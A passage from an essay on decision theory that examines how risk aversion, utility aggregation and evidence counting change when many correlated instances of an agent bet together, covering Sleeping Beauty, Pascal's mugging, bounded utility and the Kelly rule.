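Utility of the sum: u(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The expected sum of utilities is 4.885n if all accept and 5.011n if all refuse, so refusing is better for every n. This holds whether or not the coins are separate, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are correlated.

The utility of the sum does depend on this. Two instances with separate coins together end up with $700 with probability ¼, $400 with probability ½ and $100 with probability ¼. The expected logarithm of that total is about 5.785, compared with about 5.704 for the $300 they would keep by refusing, so two instances are enough for the agent to accept. The table shows the sure change in each instance's wealth, in dollars, that would be as good as everyone accepting.

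| What each instance values | 1 instance | 2 instances | 10 instances | 100 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own utility | −18 | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| The sum of everyone's utilities | −18 | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| The utility of everyone's total wealth | −18 | 13 | 44 | 49 |

With a million instances, hardly any risk remains. If all accept, about half end up with $350 and the rest with $50. Average wealth is almost certain to rise from $150 to about $200, and average utility to fall from 5.011 to about 4.885. An agent that adds utilities refuses because it thinks a dollar matters more to someone with $50 than to someone with $350, so at this scale it is objecting to inequality rather than risk.

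Armstrong's theorem therefore implies that a cautious agent comes close to maximising the expected value of whatever quantity it adds up. If an REU agent adds utilities, its risk function r matters less as the number of instances grows, but the curvature of its utility function u still affects its choices. A thousand copies of the coffee drinker who cannot tolerate a second cup would lose about half their total enjoyment by gambling, and adding more copies would not change that proportion. If the drinker would enjoy two cups, the copies would get about the same total enjoyment whether or not they gambled.

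An instance might also care about the average winnings instead of the total. When the number of instances is fixed, this makes no difference to an agent that subtracts a standard deviation, or to an REU agent with utility linear in dollars, because dividing every result by n does not change how either agent ranks the options. But it can reverse the choice of an agent with exponential utility. At c = $100, an agent that values the total refuses any number of standard bets. One that values the average finds two bets about as good as losing $1.65 and three about as good as gaining $14, so it accepts when there are three or more instances.

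### Ann, Bob and Kate

When the winnings are other people's welfare, it is not obvious that an agent may be risk-averse about the total. In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, Thomas asks whether someone who wants to maximise total welfare under certainty could be risk-averse about it under uncertainty.

In one of Thomas's examples, Kate faces an even chance of a welfare level of 10 or −1, and the alternative is a certain 0. Ann and Bob each face the same gamble, but a single coin decides both results, so one gets 10 and the other gets −1. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation from expected total welfare values Kate's gamble at 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 and refuses it for her. It values Ann and Bob's gambles together at 9, because their total is certain, and accepts them.

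Thomas's first principle rules this out. The principle is that if everyone in one choice has the same prospects as everyone in another, we should choose the same way in both. Ann, Bob and Kate have identical prospects. The second principle is that, in each possible state of the world, only the number of people at each welfare level matters, not who they are. Thomas proves that these two principles, applied to the view that more total welfare is better, require an agent to maximise expected total welfare.

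On this view, the number of instances should never change the answer. Whether a gamble with people's welfare is good or bad doesn't depend on whether one person or a million people face it. An audience member asked Thomas how one person taking a bet ten times differs from ten people each taking it once, and he deferred the question until after the talk. His first principle suggests an answer. Taking ten bets makes one person's overall result safer, but ten people with one bet each all face the risk of a single bet, even though their combined total is safer.

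A defender of caution about totals would have to reject the first principle. Thomas limits it to reasons that come from what is good for each person individually, and sets aside concerns such as equality. The principle has little bearing on instances that want money for a shared cause, because their own welfare is then not what matters. Thomas also acknowledges that it leads to serious problems when there are infinitely many people, so it can't simply replace the argument from an infinite universe.

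### Regions, branches and possible worlds

An agent might look for other instances in distant regions of its own universe, in other branches of a quantum universe, or in merely possible worlds. The differences among these cases affect whether it should accept the standard bet.

If a hundred instances in distant regions each accept a bet on a separate coin, a hundred bets really take place, and the agent that subtracts one standard deviation still values them together at $3,500.

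Suppose instead that there is only one instance, which is unsure which of a hundred possible worlds it lives in. It would win the bet in fifty of them and lose in the rest. Only one bet takes place, and the agent values it at minus $100, as before. The hundred possibilities already appear in the calculation as probabilities of 1% each. Adding up their results would give $5,000, but nobody would receive that money. Even an updateless agent, which keeps the original probabilities of possibilities it has ruled out, does not count those possibilities as additional bets.

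Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, explains that people normally give little weight to unlikely versions of themselves because they are confident that these versions will never exist: "I have no duty of care to a Man Who Never Was." If the possible worlds contain different numbers of instances, the agent should add up the winnings within each world and then apply its attitude to risk across the worlds.

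Quantum branches are harder to classify. On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch. Each branch has a weight, and the Born rule, the standard rule for quantum probabilities, says that these weights are the probabilities that experimenters observe. If a quantum coin decides the standard bet, the agent will have successors who win $200 and successors who lose $100, with a weight of one half for each group. Both results are real, so their weighted total is certain:

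½ × 200 + ½ × (−100) = 50 dollars

The two formulas distinguished earlier also give different answers here. An agent with $150 that takes the logarithm of the weighted total gets ln 200, or about 5.298, and accepts even a single bet. An agent that takes the weighted sum of the logarithms gets 4.885 and refuses it.

| Where the results occur | What takes place | Value of accepting, mean minus one standard deviation |
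|---|---|---|
| A hundred distant regions | A hundred bets | 3,500 |
| Two branches of equal weight | Both results of one bet | 50 for the weighted total, −100 for the spread across branches |
| A hundred possible worlds | One bet | −100 |

### What branching leaves to the agent's values

The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that a rational agent in a branching universe must maximize the weighted sum of utilities, with the Born weights in place of probabilities. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) derives the weights from conditions on the agent's preferences, but the utility function comes from those preferences and can have any curvature. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* interprets the agent as caring about its future branches in proportion to their weights.

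If these arguments succeed, branching gives a cautious expected-utility maximiser no reason to change its bets. Wallace also extended the result to agents who are unsure whether the universe branches. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) explains that a single set of quasi-probabilities then covers both possible worlds and branches.

Counting branches doesn't give a definite number of instances either. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, Wallace (2005) imagines a quantum coin that is tossed once, then again only if it lands heads. This produces three branches, two of which began with heads. If branches count equally at each split, the first toss has a one in two chance of landing heads, but if the final branches count equally, the chance is two in three. Wallace shows that plausible principles require both answers, so no strategy is rational in a universe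 that has branches but no weights. Giving the tails branch a weight of ½ and each heads branch a weight of ¼ removes the contradiction. In quantum mechanics, the number of branches also depends on how finely one describes them, so an agent has no definite number of successors. Wallace never published the paper and warns readers not to assume he still agrees with it, but the example is sound without the rest of his theory.

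Price objects that a branching universe gives agents something new to care about, how results are distributed across its branches. Choosing between bets then resembles dividing goods among a group of people, where a weighted sum has the familiar fault of letting small gains for many outweigh a terrible loss for one. In his example, a hospital offers to grow a new leg for a swimmer who lost one to a shark. The swimmer then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. Price finds this disturbing, and would find it no less so if the copy woke up on a branch of very low weight.

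Someone who shares this reaction might refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level. The same person might also buy lottery tickets, accepting a trivial loss on most branches to make sure one successor wins the jackpot. Concern for distribution can therefore make an agent more or less cautious than one who maximizes ordinary expected utility.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves replies that the successors, unlike the members of a group, are all the same agent. Price answers that decision theory depends on what the chooser values now, not on which future people are the chooser. This seems right, since people can gamble on behalf of their children, and an agent may care about its successors in the same way. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) raises a further difficulty for deriving the weights from rationality. Some agents who have been just like you until now will break every rule of rational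 choice and do very well. Their branches have low weight, but one cannot dismiss them as improbable before showing that weights are probabilities.

Branching might make both results of a bet real, but the agent's values determine whether it applies its caution to the weighted total of winnings across branches or to their spread. If a bet is on a fact that all branches share, such as a distant digit of π, it has the same result in every branch, so branching doesn't make both results real.

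### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

In the examples so far, neither accepting nor winning a bet changed the number of instances. When that number depends on the result, the odds at which an agent should bet depend on which winnings it adds up, even if it is not averse to risk.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and, after a drug erases her memory of that day, on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. Halfers say she should still give heads a probability of ½, since she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders say ⅓, because if the researchers repeat the experiment many times, a third of awakenings follow heads.

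Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the question of probability and asks what Beauty should pay for a coupon. At each awakening she can buy one that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Her utility is linear in money, and she will make the same choice whenever she wakes. Suppose she buys at a price of x pounds. If she cares about the total across awakenings, the policy is worth

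½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below ⅔ of a pound. If she averages over awakenings, it is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should buy only below ½. The adder bets as a thirder would and the averager as a halfer would, although both use a probability of ½ for the coin.

Selfish copies can bet either way. Armstrong considers a version in which the researchers create one copy after heads and two after tails, and calls the possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads then has two equally likely forms, depending on which copy exists. If Beauty values only her own body's winnings, buying is worth nothing to her when Snow White is the one who exists, so its value is

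¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4

and she pays up to ⅔. If she identifies with whichever copy exists after heads, she counts a loss of x in both forms and pays only up to ½.

The most an averager will pay also depends on whom she includes. With Ω other people in the average, she pays up to 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. This is 50p with no others and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as Ω grows. In a large universe, averaging over everyone therefore leads to almost the same bets as adding. Thomas's two principles give 67p even without the other people, because they require someone who values average welfare to maximise expected total welfare divided by expected population. The purchase does not affect the population, so this agent ranks the options by expected total welfare.

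Anthropic Decision Theory extends this reasoning to agents that are not identical. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make choices that fit it. An agent following the theory adopts such a linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the probabilities an outsider would give. Armstrong describes the theory as the version of updateless and functional decision theory for problems of this kind. The theory is incomplete for agents with different interests, because they may prefer different linkings and need a way to divide the gains.

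One coin decides whether the coupons pay, so buying a second coupon does not spread the risk. An REU agent with r(p) = p² that adds its winnings across awakenings values the policy of buying at price x, in pounds, at −x + ¼ × (2 − x), so it pays at most 40p per coupon. If it averages its winnings instead, it pays at most 25p.

Armstrong also applies the theory to Nick Bostrom's case of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Two physical theories are equally plausible, but one implies a trillion trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder is almost certain that the larger universe is real and will bet on it at a trillion trillion to one, even against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong argues that a philosopher who adds the winnings of all similar philosophers should accept those odds, because there are a trillion trillion winners if the larger universe is real. A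 philosopher who is selfish in the sense that led Beauty to pay 50p should accept only even odds. Adding the winnings justifies the long-odds bet without extraordinary confidence about physics, but it requires the philosopher to care about a great many strangers.

### Probabilities that already include the copies

Beauty can pay too much if she uses a thirder's probability and also counts both coupons. The table shows the highest price she would pay under each combination.

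| Her probability of tails | Counts only the present coupon | Counts the coupons at every awakening |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 50p | 67p |
| ⅔ | 67p | 80p |

A causal decision theorist counts only the present coupon, while an evidential decision theorist counts both. An evidential thirder values buying at ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × 2(1 − x), which is positive when the price x is below 80p. But a policy of buying at 75p loses 12.5p per experiment on average. The evidential thirder's calculation counts the extra tails awakening twice, first in the higher probability of tails and again in the doubled payoff.

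A bookmaker can turn this mistake into a certain loss. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) restates a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs to show this. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each awakening, she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder counts the winnings from both tails awakenings, so she values this second bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0 and accepts if the bookmaker adds a few cents. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she loses about $5 either way.

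Christopher Hitchcock had earlier devised a similar trap for causal halfers. Zhang argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem and concludes that Beauty should be an evidential halfer. The bets do not establish this, because a causal thirder also pays 67p. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a causal thirder always maximises her overall expected payout when the payoffs add up, while *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) makes the same kind of argument against evidential decision theorists. Such bets can show that a probability and a decision theory combine badly, but not which of the two is at fault.

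### Counting the same evidence twice

The same mistake can occur when the total number of copies is fixed. Suppose N copies of an agent, spread across a large universe, all give the same mathematical statement an even chance of being true. Each has its own calculator that is right 99% of the time. One copy's calculator shows "true". A bet on the statement wins $1 if it is true and loses L dollars if it is false. How large a loss should that copy risk?

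If the agent considers only itself, it updates its probability to 99% and accepts when 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × L, which means when L is below 99. An agent that cares about the total winnings of all its copies might reason as follows:

1. The calculator shows "true", so the statement is 99% likely to be true.
2. If it is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and accept along with the agent, and together they win 0.99N dollars.
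3. If it is false, only 0.01N copies see "true" and accept, and together they lose 0.01N × L dollars.

The value of accepting is then

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × L

which is positive whenever L is below 9,801. The agent bets at 9,801 to 1, as if it were 99.99% sure, on the word of a calculator that is wrong one time in a hundred.

The calculator's reading has entered the calculation twice, once in the probability of the statement and once in the number of copies that saw the same reading. An updateless agent instead evaluates the policy "accept if the calculator shows true" using its original probability:

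½ × 0.99N − ½ × 0.01N × L

This is positive when L is below $99, so the agent accepts odds of up to 99 to 1. At L = $1,000, the agent that double counts values accepting at about $0.88N, but the policy of accepting loses about $4.50N on average.

An agent could also avoid the mistake by updating to 99% and then counting only its own bet, or by averaging over the copies that saw the same reading. The mistake comes from combining updated probabilities with a total whose size depends on whether the statement is true. If each copy considered a different statement, with its own even chance of being true, the number of copies seeing "true" would be unrelated to whether the agent's own statement was true, and the agent would bet at 99 to 1 even if it updated and added the copies' winnings.

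More generally, double counting squares the odds. The agent risks too much when the evidence makes a win more likely than not, and it can be too cautious when the evidence is against a win. Suppose the same fact decides the standard bet for every copy, and a signal that is right 60% of the time indicates a loss. The chance of winning is then 40%, so the odds are 2 to 3 and the bet is worth $20 on average. Double counting changes the odds to 4 to 9, which is below the 1 to 2 that the bet requires, so even a risk-neutral agent refuses.

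Risk aversion does not prevent the mistake. With r(p) = p², an REU agent that adds winnings and keeps its original probabilities bets on the calculator at up to 33 to 1. It is more cautious than a risk-neutral agent because all the copies are betting on the same fact. If it adds winnings and also updates its probabilities, it bets at up to about 4,876 to 1.

Double counting can also lead a cautious agent to accept a shared risk that it should refuse. Suppose again that the bets may be a swindle, in which every accepted bet loses $100, and that the chance of this is 50%. Each instance now inspects the bets itself, with 90% accuracy, and accepts only if its verdict is "honest". If the bets are honest, 90% of the instances accept and win an average of $50 each, for a total of about 45N dollars. If they are a swindle, 10% accept, for a total loss of 10N. The mean is 17.5N and the standard deviation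 is 27.5N, so an agent that subtracts one standard deviation values the policy at −10N and refuses. If it first updates to a 90% chance that the bets are honest, the mean rises to 39.5N and the standard deviation falls to 16.5N, so it values the policy at 23N and accepts.

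## Long shots and bets that compound

An agent may count its instances correctly and still have too few for their wins and losses to average out. Ten can be enough for the standard bet, which pays off half the time. When a bet almost never pays off, even a million instances may all lose. Bets that compound, in which each round stakes everything won so far, also become long shots after a few rounds.

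### How many instances a long shot needs

Suppose each of n instances has a separate chance p of winning a prize G, and taking part costs next to nothing. The total has a mean of npG and a standard deviation of G√(np(1 − p)). The agent that subtracts one standard deviation accepts when the mean is larger, which means

n > (1 − p)/p

For a small p this is about 1/p, so the agent accepts once its instances would win an average of one prize between them. The agent that goes by the median needs a better than even chance of at least one prize, so (1 − p)ⁿ must be below one half, which means n must be above about 0.69/p. For the free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100, the first agent needs ten instances and the second needs seven.

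An agent that subtracts k standard deviations needs about k²/p bets. For k = ½, the value used in *Extreme risks: when not to use expected utility*, that is about 1/(4p).

An agent needs far more instances when gambling means giving up something worth much of the expected prize. If m is the share of the expected prize left after subtracting what is given up, the agent that subtracts one standard deviation needs about 1/(pm²) instances, where p is the chance of success. In the roulette case, gambling gives up the one life that the safe option would have saved, and m is only 1/38. This agent therefore needed about 52,000 repetitions, although the chance of success was 1 in 37.

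### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky gave the best-known example of a long shot in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

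The threat is almost certainly empty, but it can be described briefly. A standard way of assigning probabilities to hypotheses halves the probability for each extra bit in the shortest description. Adding a few symbols to the threat can therefore increase the number of victims by a much larger factor than it reduces the probability. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI calculated this way, tiny differences between tiny probabilities would dominate everything it did.

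*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) uses smaller numbers. A mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ days of happy life in exchange for a wallet worth one day. Pascal thinks the probability that the mugger is honest and able to deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, so the offer is worth 100 days on average. The table shows how many instances each kind of agent would need to hand over the wallet, if each instance met its own mugger and the muggers' honesty were independent.

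| Agent's rule | Instances needed to pay |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 |
| REU with r(p) = p², linear utility | about 10¹⁴ |
| Median | about 0.69 × 10¹⁶ |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | about 1.02 × 10¹⁶ |

The REU agent gives in surprisingly early. With 10¹⁴ instances, there is only a 1% chance that any of them receives anything. The agent squares that chance to get a weight of one ten-thousandth, but 10¹⁸ days multiplied by that weight is still worth as much as all the wallets combined.

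These figures assume that the agent knows p, but nobody can estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ reliably. Russell asks whether Pascal could protect himself by planning for his own errors. Suppose half of all muggers have a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest and half have 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average probability is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers a prize that makes the deal look worth 1.5 days. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the deal is really worth about 0.75 days. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to offer a prize ten thousand times as large, and the deal is really worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. Allowing for error changes how large a prize must be to justify paying, but a large enough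 prize always exists.

Armstrong argued in *In conclusion* that a person who meets one mugger is free to refuse, but someone who expected to meet the mugger 3^^^3 times would have to follow expected utility. For rare and extreme cases, he preferred a rule that penalises enormous standard deviations and approaches expected utility as such cases become common. He thought, for instance, that the value of extra money to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation he favoured, rose more than proportionally with the amount, but he would still have been disappointed if it had spent its income on lottery tickets.

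### Ignoring what will not happen in a lifetime

In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, Sotala proposes a rule for using this freedom. He suggests ignoring a probability if the number of deals one could make, multiplied by that probability, is less than one. For example, suppose someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ chance of doing so. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none paid off would be 0.999999999998. The rule's threshold is almost the same as 1/p for the agent that subtracts a standard deviation, and a commenter noted that the rule is also close to following the median.

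Sotala concedes that with the threshold at one, the rule implies that people shouldn't wear seat belts. A lower threshold avoids this, but the argument doesn't determine how low it should be. One commenter complained that choosing a number to get the right answers only excludes the mugger by definition. The rule also changes abruptly at the threshold. For someone who will live 80 years, a catastrophe that strikes every 80.01 years on average would be ignored, while one that strikes every 79.99 years could outweigh everything else. Uncertainty about one's lifespan would smooth the change, but a large enough catastrophe would still come to dominate a person's decisions within a narrow range of probabilities.

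The rule's result also depends on whether risks are considered separately or together. Suppose unhealthy eating adds a one in a million chance of each of a million diseases. Each disease falls below the threshold, even though together they give about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Another commenter described an inverse lottery. Ten thousand people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, must pay $20,000, and each of the others receives $1. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will treat a ticket as a free dollar. But if all ten thousand tickets go to instances of one agent, the group is certain to lose $10,001.

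### Counting instances instead of years

Sotala left open whose lifetime should count. One reader objected that the principles of rationality should not depend on how long a person expects to live, or on whether years spent frozen count as part of a life. Sotala answered that expected lifetime is just another fact about the world that bears on a choice.

It is natural for a logical agent to count all the bets that its decision settles. At p = 10⁻²¹, one lifetime of 1.9 billion deals would almost certainly bring no success, but about 530 billion instances with a lifetime of deals each would bring the expected number of successes to one. Sotala's rule would then stop ignoring the offer. In an infinite universe, the rule would not ignore any fixed probability above zero, however small.

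*Biting the bullet on Pascal's mugging* reaches a similar conclusion without correlated choices. It compares saving one life with a one in a quadrillion chance of saving a quadrillion and one. A god who makes this choice for enough independent worlds is almost certain to save more lives by gambling everywhere than by playing safe everywhere. The number of worlds must be very large because the gamble's advantage is so small. The agent that subtracts one standard deviation would need about 10⁴⁵ worlds to prefer the gamble, even though the gamble succeeds on average once per quadrillion worlds.

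The post then argues that a person with only one world should gamble too, since it would be absurd for the right choice to depend on worlds that the choice cannot affect. A cautious person can use the same premise to argue that because they should refuse in one world, the god should refuse as well. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, count such dependence on remote events as a drawback of theories that turn down long shots. A logical agent has a partial answer, because it regards distant instances as places where its own decision is carried out, and so it can gamble if they exist and refuse if they don't.

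A comment under *ECL potential objections and FAQ* makes the same point about lottery tickets and voting, which are unlikely to make a difference locally but may be likely to make one across many correlated agents. The comment adds that shared outcomes limit this effect. The limit is severe for Yudkowsky's mugger, because whether anyone has powers from outside the simulation is plausibly a single fact shared by every instance. If so, all 10¹⁷ instances face the same long shot together.

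An agent that chooses policies must also consider that being known to pay will attract liars. Suppose a policy of paying Russell's mugger brings a thousand extra liars for every mugger who would have come anyway. The chance that any given mugger is honest then falls to about 10⁻¹⁹, and the expected value of the offer is a tenth of a day, which is less than the wallet is worth. Having more instances of the agent does not help, because the bet now loses on average, though the muggers can still raise the offer.

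### Bounded utility

The main alternative keeps expected utility but caps how much utility any outcome can have. With such a cap, a small enough probability makes any prize negligible. Several commenters on Sotala's post preferred this approach because it satisfies the independence axiom, whereas ignoring small probabilities violates it.

The exponential function u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/c) has such a ceiling, at 1. If x is measured in days of life and c is a million days, an agent with this function would give up at most 10⁻¹⁰ of a day, or about nine millionths of a second, for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any prize. As with the standard bet, more independent instances make no difference to this agent.

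An agent with a different bounded utility function may still pay the mugger. Suppose its utility levels off for gains but falls only in proportion to losses. With 10¹⁸ instances, Russell's muggers would deliver about a hundred prizes, and the chance that none is honest is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent is nearly certain to gain, so it pays. A ceiling on utility therefore protects a single agent from the mugger, but it protects a large group only if utility also falls steeply enough as losses grow.

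A ceiling on utility also causes problems. *Against Expected Utility* describes a utility function that levels off at around a thousand lives, so that saving 2,000 is only 0.001% better than saving 1,000. An agent with this function would choose saving 1,000 lives for certain over a 99% chance of saving 2,000. A commenter replied that this ceiling is far too low, which is fair, but a higher one causes the same problem with larger populations. This is why Sotala wanted value to stay proportional to the number of lives. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that when an outcome's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, bounded theories recommend some prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

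Anyone who refuses long shots also has to stop somewhere in a series of attractive trades. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, each trade multiplies a prize by ten billion and lowers its probability by 0.00001%. If each trade removes that proportion of the remaining chance, about 370 million trades turn a sure gain into a 10⁻¹⁶ chance. An agent with bounded utility stops once the prize's utility is so close to the upper bound that multiplying the prize again adds almost nothing. It then has to accept that a prize ten billion times larger is not worth reducing the chance of winning by one part in ten million.

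### Bets without a mean

Some bets have no finite expected value for a large group's average winnings to approach. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible outcome adds $1 to the mean (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the mean is infinite. The average winnings of n independent players are typically around log₂ n dollars, so the break-even price keeps rising with the number of players, from about $20 a game for a million to about $40 for a trillion. At $30 a game, a million instances would most likely lose money and a trillion would most likely gain.

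In the Pasadena game, a player whose first head comes on toss k wins 2ᵏ/k dollars if k is odd and loses that amount if k is even. The mean is the sum of 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on, which depends on the order in which the terms are added. The average result for a large group is very likely to be near $0.69, but with probability 1 the average does not converge to that value as the group grows. When outcomes depend on one another, Wilkinson excludes both games from the argument about an infinite universe because their variance is unbounded.

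A bet can also have a finite mean but an infinite standard deviation. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the bet pays 1.5ᵏ dollars if the first head comes on toss k. The mean payout is $3, and the average across many players approaches $3. The agent that subtracts a standard deviation from the mean would still refuse to play for free, however many instances it has.

Pascal's mugging may have no well-defined expected utility. *Against Expected Utility* points out that, besides the mugger's threat, there are less likely hypotheses with even larger stakes, and the sum over all of them need not converge. If it doesn't, an agent with unbounded utility has no expected utility to maximise, whereas bounded utility always gives a finite answer.

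### Double or nothing

The bets so far add to or subtract from a total, but others multiply what the agent already has. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. In the exchange quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), Bankman-Fried first asked that the Earths be in universes that do not interact, since otherwise the first might have colonised the second anyway. He then took the bet as a pure hypothetical, and Cowen asked what chance there was of anything being left.

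After t rounds, a player has 2ᵗ times the original stake with probability 0.51ᵗ and nothing otherwise, so the mean is 1.02ᵗ times the stake. The last column shows how many independent instances there must be for the agent that subtracts one standard deviation to prefer playing every round to not playing.

| Rounds | Chance of keeping anything | Mean, in stakes | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
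| 1 | 51% | 1.02 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.22 | 26,000 |
| 20 | 1.4 in a million | 1.49 | 6.6 million |
| 50 | 2.4 in 10¹⁵ | 2.69 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 5.7 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ |

One instance that plays twenty rounds will almost certainly lose everything. If a billion instances each play twenty rounds with separate coins, about 1,400 of them win, and each winner ends up with about a million times its stake. The total is 1.49 billion stakes on average and will usually be within about 3% of that. Even a quite cautious agent has good reason to play if it cares about the total.

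But if the betting continues for many more rounds, all billion instances will probably lose everything. After 31 rounds, the expected number of instances with anything left is below one. After 35, there is a 94% chance that none have anything left, although the mean amount per instance is twice the original stake. A thousand times as many instances would allow only about ten more rounds.

*Flipping out: the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* argues that there is no paradox for someone who fully accepts the premise that each win at least doubles utility. Many people probably don't accept it, because they think a second Earth is less valuable than the first. If utility is bounded, nobody can offer the game for long, since an outcome worth more than half the maximum cannot become twice as good. In Cowen's version, having many instances helps only if they play in separate universes, because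 a losing flip destroys a whole universe and every instance in it.

### Growth along one history

The Kelly rule avoids ruin by staking only part of one's wealth. If a bet wins b dollars per dollar staked with probability p, the rule stakes the fraction

f = p − (1 − p)/b

For an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning, the Kelly fraction is 2% of wealth. Betting this fraction each time maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, and an agent with logarithmic utility would choose the same amount.

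*Weird Things About Money* has an example with a larger advantage, a bet that triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half. Under the Kelly rule, the player stakes a quarter of their wealth each round. The table compares the results of this strategy and of staking everything over twenty rounds, in multiples of the starting wealth.

| Strategy | Median result | Mean result | Chance of keeping anything |
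|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 0 | 3,325 | about 1 in a million |
| Stake a quarter | 3.25 | 10.5 | certain |

The Kelly player finishes ahead in all but about one history in a million. But a billion independent instances that staked everything would together have over 300 times as much as a billion that followed the Kelly rule.

Ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, builds on this difference. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over many parallel histories at one time. Wealth is not ergodic when bets repeatedly multiply it. Peters argues that because a person lives through only one history, they should care about growth over time rather than an average over histories that never happen. This argument is persuasive for someone who will play many rounds and wants wealth for their own use. But for an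 agent with many instances, the parallel histories do happen, and if it cares about their total, it should care about the average across them.

A commenter on *Weird Things About Money* describes the conflict as one between two limits. The Kelly rule wins for any number of players if the game lasts long enough, and staking everything wins for any length of game if there are enough players. The commenter adds that the Kelly rule should presumably give way to ordinary maximisation as the last round approaches, and that logarithmic utility does not produce this change.

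The Kelly rule is less cautious when an agent applies it to its instances' combined wealth. With fifty instances betting on separate 51% coins, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of that combined wealth has each instance stake about 98% of its money on a single round, instead of 2%. If the instances could share their winnings after every round, a large group could continue indefinitely, and its total would grow by close to 2% a round. Instances in different galaxies can't share winnings, so each one that loses has almost nothing left to bet, and the group effectively shrinks by nearly half every round.

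With infinitely many instances, some would survive any fixed number of rounds, so the limit on rounds would disappear. A risk-neutral agent would then always prefer to play one more round. But if it never stopped, every instance would lose everything with probability 1, so it would have to choose a stopping point even though a later one would always be better.
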